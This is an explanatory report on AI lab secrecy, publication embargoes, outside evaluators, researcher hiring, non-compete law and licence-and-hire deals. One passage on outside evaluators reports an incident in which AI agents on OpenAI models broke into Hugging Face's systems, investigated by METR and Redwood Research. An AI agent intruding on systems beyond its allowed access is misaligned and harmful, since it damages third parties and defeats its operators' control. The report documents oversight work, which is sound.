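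OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, and in March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's method as well as its weights. The GPT-4 technical report gave test results but not the model's size, architecture, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He expected AI eventually to match human intelligence and become so powerful that sharing it openly would plainly be unwise.

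Google changed its publication rules the same year. Researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use their findings in its products, according to Fox Business, which relied on a Washington Post report from people familiar with the meeting. Google was partly reacting to concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

By February 2024 Google had disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked, and Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the man looked at him as if he were crazy. Big companies still published many papers, but the papers were less likely to explain their most advanced models. Albergotti called Meta the only exception, because it published its research and released the weights of its Llama models.

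Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules again in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The Financial Times also reported an embargo of up to six months on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic.

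A six-month delay can matter in a field that moves this fast. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that new ideas make training three times as efficient each year. A follower whose ideas are always six months old then needs √3, or about 1.7, times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. A single company's embargo would set its followers back less than that, because they also learn from everyone else and may find the same ideas themselves.

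### Competition or safety?

A company can have several reasons for keeping something secret, and safety sounds better in public than profit. The terms on which the company withholds it are therefore better evidence of its reasons than the explanation it gives.

Google's 2023 rule seems to have had a commercial motive. Waiting until a method was built into a product would give Google a head start, but it would not make a dangerous method safe to publish. The DeepMind scientists likewise said that the later restrictions were meant to protect the company's lead.

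The case for a safety motive is strongest for GPT-2. OpenAI had no comparable product to protect, named a specific danger, and released the whole model within the year. Sceptics can point out that the warning attracted a lot of attention, and that a month later OpenAI announced it was creating a company that could take investment. That timing doesn't show that the concern was insincere.

The evidence is mixed, but competition seems to have been the stronger reason for secrecy about GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withholding research on capabilities. But a laboratory that feared faster AI progress would withhold much the same research, so we cannot infer a laboratory's motive from this policy alone.

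The usual argument about misuse applies better to model weights than to papers. As the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris points out, anyone who downloads a model can disable its safety features. Someone who reads about a training method still has to pay for the training run. Sutskever worried more broadly about how powerful AI would become, and a published method could help a rich company or a state build powerful AI sooner.

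Companies also have a legal reason for secrecy. Fox Business notes that a developer may be liable if it trained a model on copyrighted material, and authors could use a detailed list of training data to work out whom to sue. Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how expensive such claims can become.

### How much companies still disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the source of the training data to the number of people who use the finished model. This third edition, published in December 2025, was still the latest when Exame reported on it in October 2026.

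| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on the other six |

The average rose and then fell partly because the test changed. In 2024 companies could earn points by disclosing new information in their reports, and on average they did so on about 17 questions. In 2025 the researchers changed many questions and made several of them harder, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That year 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37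 points.

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation used to train its main model (6 × 10²³ FLOP), the energy consumed and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it still had one of the highest scores. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14.

The total score also mixes information that would help a competitor with information that mainly matters to customers, such as the rules for using a model. The questions about the model itself are the most relevant to the spread of ideas. They cover its size, its architecture and any other models the developer derived it from. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on these questions. Google had published such details of the transformer in 2017.

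A company can score low even if it has contributed a lot to open research. DeepSeek scored only 32, though R1 has widely influenced how others train their models, while IBM scored 95 without comparable influence. IBM and the two companies ranked next, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest laboratories want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

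### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematics produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. These numbers do not give a success rate, because one family may contain several proofs of the same result and OpenAI published only what it judged significant.

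OpenAI had been less forthcoming in September, when it announced that a model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. Under the rules of open science, researchers get credit for a discovery by disclosing it, but OpenAI was asking for credit before it had done so.

An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study urged AI companies to publish such results promptly. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group also urged them to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute used. OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of this advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on attempted problems and an estimate of the computing used. The average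 result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's paid services. Outsiders cannot convert that into FLOP without knowing how much computing the service uses.

OpenAI did not name the model that wrote the papers or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It also withheld the weights and the training method, so mathematicians get hundreds of claimed theorems but the release does very little to help rival laboratories build a similar system.

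Mathematics suits this kind of partial openness because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The other manuscripts need human referees, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. The advisory group has not endorsed the results. Readers would find it much harder to trust an experimental result if they could not examine the method.

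### What may outside evaluators publish?

Outsiders can also learn about an unreleased model from independent evaluators, who test it for dangerous behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were preparing to let evaluators work inside their offices, with much more access than customers have.

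In October Reuters reported that both companies, fearing for their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may tell readers if it has made major cuts.

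The two people spoke anonymously, but the companies' replies confirm part of their account. Anthropic claims the right to approve some reports, and OpenAI claims the right to cut material from all of them. It therefore matters who decides what is confidential, because a description of how a laboratory trained its model may be both a valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model behaves dangerously.

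A company can influence a report without rewriting its conclusions, as an investigation earlier in the year shows. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI then removed non-public information from their report.

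METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They said nothing important to their conclusions had been removed apart from those redactions. They also said they had edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators after a serious incident. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission has a reason to be tactful even if the contract allows complete freedom.

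More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

The companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having laboratory employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone stationed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

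## How does employment decide who holds AI knowledge?

A laboratory can keep its papers unpublished and its weights on its own servers, but its researchers may leave for a rival. Who benefits from what they know depends on where they choose to work, what their contracts forbid and, for some, which borders they may cross.

### Why a few people can carry a research programme

Suppose a laboratory has twenty plausible ideas for improving a model. Only one works, and each costs $2 million in computing to test. A team that tries them in random order will need an average of 10.5 tests, costing $21 million, to find it. If the team hires someone who watched a rival test all twenty, she can identify the right one, and the team spends only $2 million confirming it. Even if she remembers only ten of the failures, skipping those reduces the expected cost to $11 million.

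Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* notes that deep learning depends heavily on tacit knowledge because it requires so much experimentation. Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe". According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring race, a recipe covers the model's size, the data mix, the order of the training stages and the tricks that made them work. People who leave also take their memory of failed experiments and how the team fixed them. Some give details away before they change jobs, when a competitor's interviewers ask how their team does things.

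A headhunter quoted in the same report estimates that about 200 people in China can lead a large training run. One of the report's examples is Zhou Chang, who worked on models for text and images at Alibaba and moved to ByteDance in 2024. The report credits him with the progress that led to Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator. That explanation is probably too simple, since ByteDance also had plenty of chips and a large team, and nobody knows how it would have done without him.

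When one researcher leaves, her old employer usually keeps most of what she knows, because her colleagues know it too. If she joins a rival, the rival gains that knowledge as well. The old employer loses it only if nobody who stays has it, which is more likely when a whole team leaves. Using the knowledge also takes compute, so the same researcher is worth more to a company with a large data centre than to a university.

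### From universities to companies

According to Brookings, the share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, while life sciences companies hired only 30 to 40% of new PhDs over the same period. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors from American computer science departments as they had in 2006. As companies took over building the largest models, they also came to lead on performance. Companies, alone or with universities, had the best system on 26% of 20 standard tests in 2013 and on 90% in 2022. Hiring cannot explain all of this, since companies were also buying far more computing power.

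The share of new PhDs going into industry has since fallen, from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report says this challenges the idea of a brain drain. The underlying counts are more informative than these percentages.

| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |

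Companies hired slightly more people than before, and universities took on nearly all the extra graduates. (The report's chart gives industry 62.75% in 2024 because it also counts graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work.) Many academic posts for new PhDs are temporary, so some of these 145 people may later move to companies. The change has not brought universities back into building leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, only one came from academia alone.

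Companies are still hiring established professors. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired more than 80 from American universities in the past few years, including physicists, economists and philosophers, according to a count by The Atlantic cited in 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026). 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists two of Anthropic's 2026 recruits as Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at Berkeley, and the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who joined while on leave. Professors on leave may return to their universities, possibly with knowledge they have promised not to share.

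### What students lose when professors leave

A university that loses a professor loses her teaching as well as her research. To measure one consequence, Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. Gofman and Jin then studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups.

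Fewer students founded AI companies when more tenured professors had left their university four to six years before graduation. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in these departures was associated with almost 5% fewer AI founders. Those who founded companies raised 20%, or about $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because those students had time to learn from the professors, while students affected by the earlier departures arrived after the professors had gone.

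Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations for the pattern. Start-ups in other kinds of software did not suffer, which suggests that the universities or their cities were not simply in decline, and 87% of the AI founders had set up in a different city from their university anyway. The affected universities attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before, which suggests that the best students did not go elsewhere once the professors left. If the professors had hired away their best students, the most recent departures should have had the largest effect, but they did not.

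The loss of knowledge is therefore the most convincing explanation, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody measured what the students knew, and founding a company is only one way to use that knowledge. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning and for those at the top ten computer science departments, who presumably knew the most that was not in textbooks.

### What laboratories pay

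The most famous figure in the hiring contest, Meta's reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million for researchers in 2025, is also among the least certain. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, sets out the conflicting accounts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that Meta was making offers to his staff, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers and called them cheap for the value such people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Altman had reason to portray Meta as buying loyalty, and Meta had reason not to raise the expectations of its next recruit.

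OpenAI's own pay is better documented. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare* reports that the Wall Street Journal found in financial documents that the company's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, or about $6 billion in total. The average per employee was 34 times that at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. It may hide very large differences between a few star researchers and everyone else.

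Such pay is easier to understand when compared with the cost of computing. A researcher who saves 5% of a $1 billion training budget saves $50 million. Ning argues that employers also consider what they would lose if a rival hired the same person, so pay depends on how scarce the skill is at that moment and may collapse when another skill becomes the bottleneck. Companies in China now compete for students too, paying doctoral interns on their most important teams 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half what such an intern earned in a month two years earlier.

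Laboratories also use pay to keep employees. An employee who leaves normally gives up any stock she has not yet earned through length of service. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has given some DeepMind researchers stock that they earn sooner. This makes an offer from Meta less tempting, but a researcher who already owns her stock loses less by resigning. Money can also attract people who will leave for more of it. 新智元 reports that Dario Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that more and more recruits were joining for the pay, not the company's mission.

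### Who is gaining researchers?

Google DeepMind used to boast that nobody left. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the next trading day. In August chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior colleagues to found a company.

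*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. For 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

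DeepMind is still growing, by 27% a year on Zeki's figures. Its share of hires has fallen partly because competitors have arrived in a region where it once had few. The ratios also make young companies look better, because new hires are unlikely to leave soon after joining. Recent hiring also affects a figure that Ning cites from another tracker, People in AI, which puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years. If a research staff has grown by about 150% in a year, most of its members joined during that year, so the median tenure must be less than a year even if nobody leaves.

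DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and related systems, although Zeki reports a net loss. Zeki bases its conclusion on the fact that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind had about two joiners for every leaver, so for every 100 people who left, it lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. The share of specialists among its staff may still have fallen.

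Zeki found that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025. Zeki relies on public information and may undercount, and its results depend heavily on how it classifies jobs. Ning cites People in AI figures for research scientists alone, which show that Meta hired 778 in a year and lost 785. The two sources may cover different months as well as different jobs. Neither measures how much a laboratory loses when a particular person leaves, though the departure of one researcher like Shazeer can worry investors more than a hundred ordinary resignations.

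### Did publication rules drive people out of DeepMind?

Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, told Nolan that the departures coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. That is plausible, since part of DeepMind's offer to academics was permission to publish. But the timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the departures, because between 2023 and 2026 Google also turned DeepMind towards improving its Gemini models, rivals offered far more money, and OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

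Five current and former employees told Nolan that the recent departures were due to cash offers, stock in rivals, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. She does not list the publication rules among their reasons. At least 39% of those who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also withhold much of their research, so the freedom to publish is unlikely to have drawn them there.

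The rules could still have played a part. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay from employers that let them publish, so a laboratory that stops allowing publication may lose people to a secretive rival that pays more. The rules were also part of a larger loss of freedom. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google". The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, of whom 13 have left, and the Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other work within a year. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that Jumper left for money and suspects he saw a better scientific opportunity. Jumper and Shazeer have not explained their decisions publicly.

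A good test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues whose papers did not. In Zeki's data, DeepMind gained ground in robotics, where the embargo on generative AI papers would matter less, but rivals were also bidding hardest for people who build language models. For now, the evidence suggests at most that the rules contributed to the departures, and money and the turn to products explain them better.

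### What an employer can stop

An employer can claim what a researcher invented and forbid her to reveal its secrets, but its power to stop her from joining a rival depends heavily on where she works.

| Legal instrument | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of inventions | The contract usually gives them to the employer, except work done in the employee's own time and with her own equipment that has nothing to do with the business | Statute gives the employer inventions that arise from the employee's normal duties; she can claim extra pay if one brings outstanding benefit |
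| Confidentiality agreement | Protects secrets after she leaves, but not her general skill | Much the same |
| Non-compete clause, which forbids work for a competitor for a time | Void for ordinary employees | Valid if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary |
| Paid notice at home, known as garden leave | Uncommon, as most employees may leave at once | Common in senior posts |

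Californian law lets a researcher keep a hobby project unrelated to her employer's business, but almost any idea about AI relates to the business of an AI company. Confidentiality rules are harder to apply. A researcher must not hand over her old employer's training settings, but she is allowed to use the judgement she developed while choosing them. When she says an experiment looks unpromising, she might not know which of the two she is drawing on.

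A non-compete clause bars an employee from leaving to work for a rival. California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 it has also forbidden employers to enforce them when the employee signed in another state. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

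Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and had kept paying them while they waited. A researcher on full pay may not suffer financially, but she falls behind. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier invented example, much of what she knew at the start will be obsolete by the end. This benefits her old employer at the expense of everyone who might have used her work in the meantime. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but no law was passed. In November 2025 it asked for views on several options, including a ban.

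### What non-competes do to movement and invention

In 1985, Michigan's legislature repealed an old competition law and, apparently by accident, made non-competes enforceable. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) treated the change as a natural experiment and used patents to track inventors between employers. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses. The drop was larger among specialists in narrow fields, who, like most AI researchers at frontier laboratories, have few potential employers other than competitors.

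Stronger non-competes also seem to reduce invention. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared American states as their laws changed and found that an average-sized increase in enforceability cut patenting by 16 to 19% over ten years. Companies that can keep their staff might need patents less, so invention could have fallen less than patenting did. But the result fits economists' common account of Silicon Valley, in which engineers carried ideas between firms and combined them.

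Employers reply that they will not train people who can leave at once for a competitor. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) found some support for this claim. Workers got about 14% more training in states with average enforcement of noncompete agreements than they would with no enforcement. Frontier laboratories train their researchers regardless, because researchers learn by running the laboratories' experiments. Companies in California still spend billions on such experiments despite the state's ban on noncompete agreements. The ban has made it easier for new laboratories to catch up with old ones, though mainly for those that can match the pay.

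### Trade-secret suits and the Ding case

An employer that cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival can still sue over the trade secrets she takes there. Under American federal law, a judge can forbid the use of a stolen secret but cannot bar someone from a job merely because of what she knows. The owner has to identify the secret and show that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Knowledge of a failed experiment can qualify as a secret, but if a rival laboratory uses that knowledge to avoid repeating the experiment, there is little evidence that anyone disclosed it.

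xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran into this difficulty when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of hiring its employees in order to get its source code and its methods for running data centres, and said that some of them had copied files before they left. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint and gave xAI a chance to amend it. Allegations about departing employees were not enough, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets. xAI had also sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, separately.

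Prosecutors had stronger evidence against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files about the chips, networks and software of Google's AI supercomputers. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing at first. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents and carries up to 15 years in prison.

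Ding left a record because he copied files. An engineer who had memorized the same designs and described them to a new employer might also have broken the law, but prosecutors would have found it much harder to prove. Legal action therefore protects documents and code better than tacit knowledge. To protect tacit knowledge, laboratories have to rely mainly on pay and loyalty.

### Borders

States have also competed for scientists. At the end of the Second World War, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists in what became Operation Paperclip, while Soviet troops put about 3,000 German scientists, engineers and craftsmen on trains east in a single operation. In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) uses these cases to argue for a similarly ruthless contest over AI researchers. He proposes giving green cards to foreigners who earn science doctorates in the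 United States and forbidding American citizens to work for Chinese AI companies.

He also describes Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech whom American officials wrongly suspected of spying and expelled in 1955. Qian went on to found China's missile and space programmes. His case is an argument against treating foreign researchers mainly as a security risk, since a researcher whom one country drives out may build a whole programme for its rival.

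Stanford HAI, using Zeki's data, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. Arrivals still exceed departures. The data exclude researchers in China, so they miss much of the competition that worries the US government, and they do not show how much of the fall is due to visa policy. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreigners, but the fee came too late to explain most of the decline. Export law may also restrict what colleagues can tell foreigners who are already in the country.

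China tries both to bring researchers home and to keep them there. Its programmes for returning scientists offer bonuses and research grants, and American prosecutors said that Ding had applied to one in Shanghai. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe instructions to particular people, not a published law.

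Travel limits keep a researcher away from foreign employers much more firmly than a non-compete does, but they have drawbacks. A Chinese scientist in California who is thinking of returning has to consider whether she could leave again. They also keep researchers from foreign conferences, where they might learn as much as they reveal.

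## What changes hands when an AI company is sold?

To get a rival's weights, patents or machines as well as its researchers, a company has to make a deal with the rival itself. The form of the deal determines who then directs the research and decides what to publish.

### Buying a company, a stake or its people

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires all the shares. The company still owns its patents, code and weights, but the buyer appoints its directors and can overrule them. An investor that buys a minority stake often pays partly in computing, and may also get the right to use the company's models or to be the only cloud provider that sells them. In a licence-and-hire deal, like Google's with Character.AI, the buyer licenses the company's technology and hires some of its staff without acquiring the company.

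| Who controls | Full purchase | Minority stake with a contract | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The buyer, though they may resign | The company | The buyer, for those it hires; the company, for the rest |
| Intellectual property | The buyer | The company; the investor may have a licence | The company; the buyer may use what it has licensed |
| Model weights | The buyer | The company; the investor may get copies | The company; the buyer may get copies |
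| Decision to publish | The buyer | The company, within the limits of the contract | Each decides about its own new work; the licence may restrict what either discloses about the old |

Large technology companies hold many minority stakes. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

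### Could DeepMind's founders bind Google?

Sellers can ask for conditions before they give up control, and DeepMind's founders asked for unusually strong ones. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as people. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gives the price as $600 million, and other press reports range from $400 million to $650 million.

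Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind, which, according to Hodson, had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But he wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that he hoped would provide them without costing him control. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from Google. Time magazine reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

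Their most ambitious condition was about who would control AGI. Before the sale, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Hodson revealed the agreement in 2019, citing a person familiar with the transaction. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not discuss the agreement or name the members. The Guardian asked about the board several times and got one answer on the record, in 2016, when Hassabis said it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters.

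The first part of DeepMind that Google absorbed was DeepMind Health, which had nothing to do with AGI. The division was developing an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. In 2016 Suleyman had promised that patient data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 the division became part of Google's own health business, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no hospital's contract would move without the hospital's consent.

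DeepMind's leaders also tried to change the company's structure. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that they proposed a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. In Singh's view, neither made financial sense for Google, which had bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses (£282 million in 2017). Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis told his staff that the effort had failed and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

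Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles.

Google may never have broken the Review Agreement, because neither company has declared that DeepMind has built AGI. The agreement's main weakness was that it covered only AGI, so until AGI existed, Google could decide everything else. It would also have been hard to enforce, because Google controlled both companies after the sale and the founders would probably have had to sue their own employer over a secret contract.

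DeepMind's leaders had leverage mainly because they and their staff could leave. Hodson notes that Google would rather have DeepMind's researchers working for it at arm's length than lose them to Facebook. The conditions that researchers cared about day to day lasted longest. The laboratory is still in London, and Hassabis runs the merged unit, with far more people and computers than he had in 2014. But by 2019 researchers were already complaining that they needed layers of internal approval to publish, which the company justified by its fear of alarming the public. The later embargo on strategic papers benefited Google's products instead.

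The sale of DeepMind suggests that founders can hold a buyer to specific promises, such as keeping an office open, when breaking them would hurt the buyer. A promise about technology that is still far off needs an enforcer the buyer does not control, such as an independent shareholder or a regulator, and DeepMind's founders had neither.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded another AI company, Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his roughly 70 colleagues. It reportedly paid Inflection about $620 million for a licence to its models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection passed much of the money on to its investors, who kept their shares in what was left of the company.

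Google and Nvidia have since made larger deals of this kind. The prices and staff numbers in this table come mostly from press reports, because the companies disclosed few of them.

| Deal | Price | People who moved | Rights acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Suleyman, co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff | Non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models |
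| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 others | Non-exclusive licence to some of its coding technology |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Chief executive Jonathan Ross and, reportedly, about 90% of the staff | Non-exclusive licence to its technology for chips that run AI models |

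Groq announced its deal with Nvidia as a licence and said it would continue under a new chief executive. Some reports describe the deal as a purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, for example, says Nvidia "bought" the company.

A company that grants a non-exclusive licence can still license the same technology to others, but it loses the people who knew how to improve it. Character.AI stopped training its own large models soon after its deal. The buyer hires only the people it wants, so the seller or a later acquirer has to pay the remaining staff. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product and brand, within days of Google's announcement.

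### Why merger reviews can miss these deals

American law requires companies to notify the authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets and then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. In 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets, but a non-exclusive licence or a job offer generally does not, so two companies can use these to complete a deal worth billions without notifying anyone. They still risk a lawsuit, because the law against anticompetitive acquisitions also covers deals that don't require notice, but the staff may have worked for the buyer for a year by the time officials sue.

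Competition authorities have begun to consider what a deal transfers, not just its legal form. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a merger under British law, because the team and its know-how had moved together. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's authority also considered it a merger but had no jurisdiction, since Inflection did little business there. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine the deal, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

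The US Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid notifying regulators. The Justice Department has scrutinised Nvidia's deal with Groq, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Investigators examined whether Nvidia had offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it had, the harm would come from how Nvidia used the technology after the deal, so reviewing the hiring alone would not reveal it.

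### How Microsoft's contract shaped OpenAI's research

Before Google's deal with Windsurf, OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. The purchase collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft, which sells a competing coding assistant, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property.

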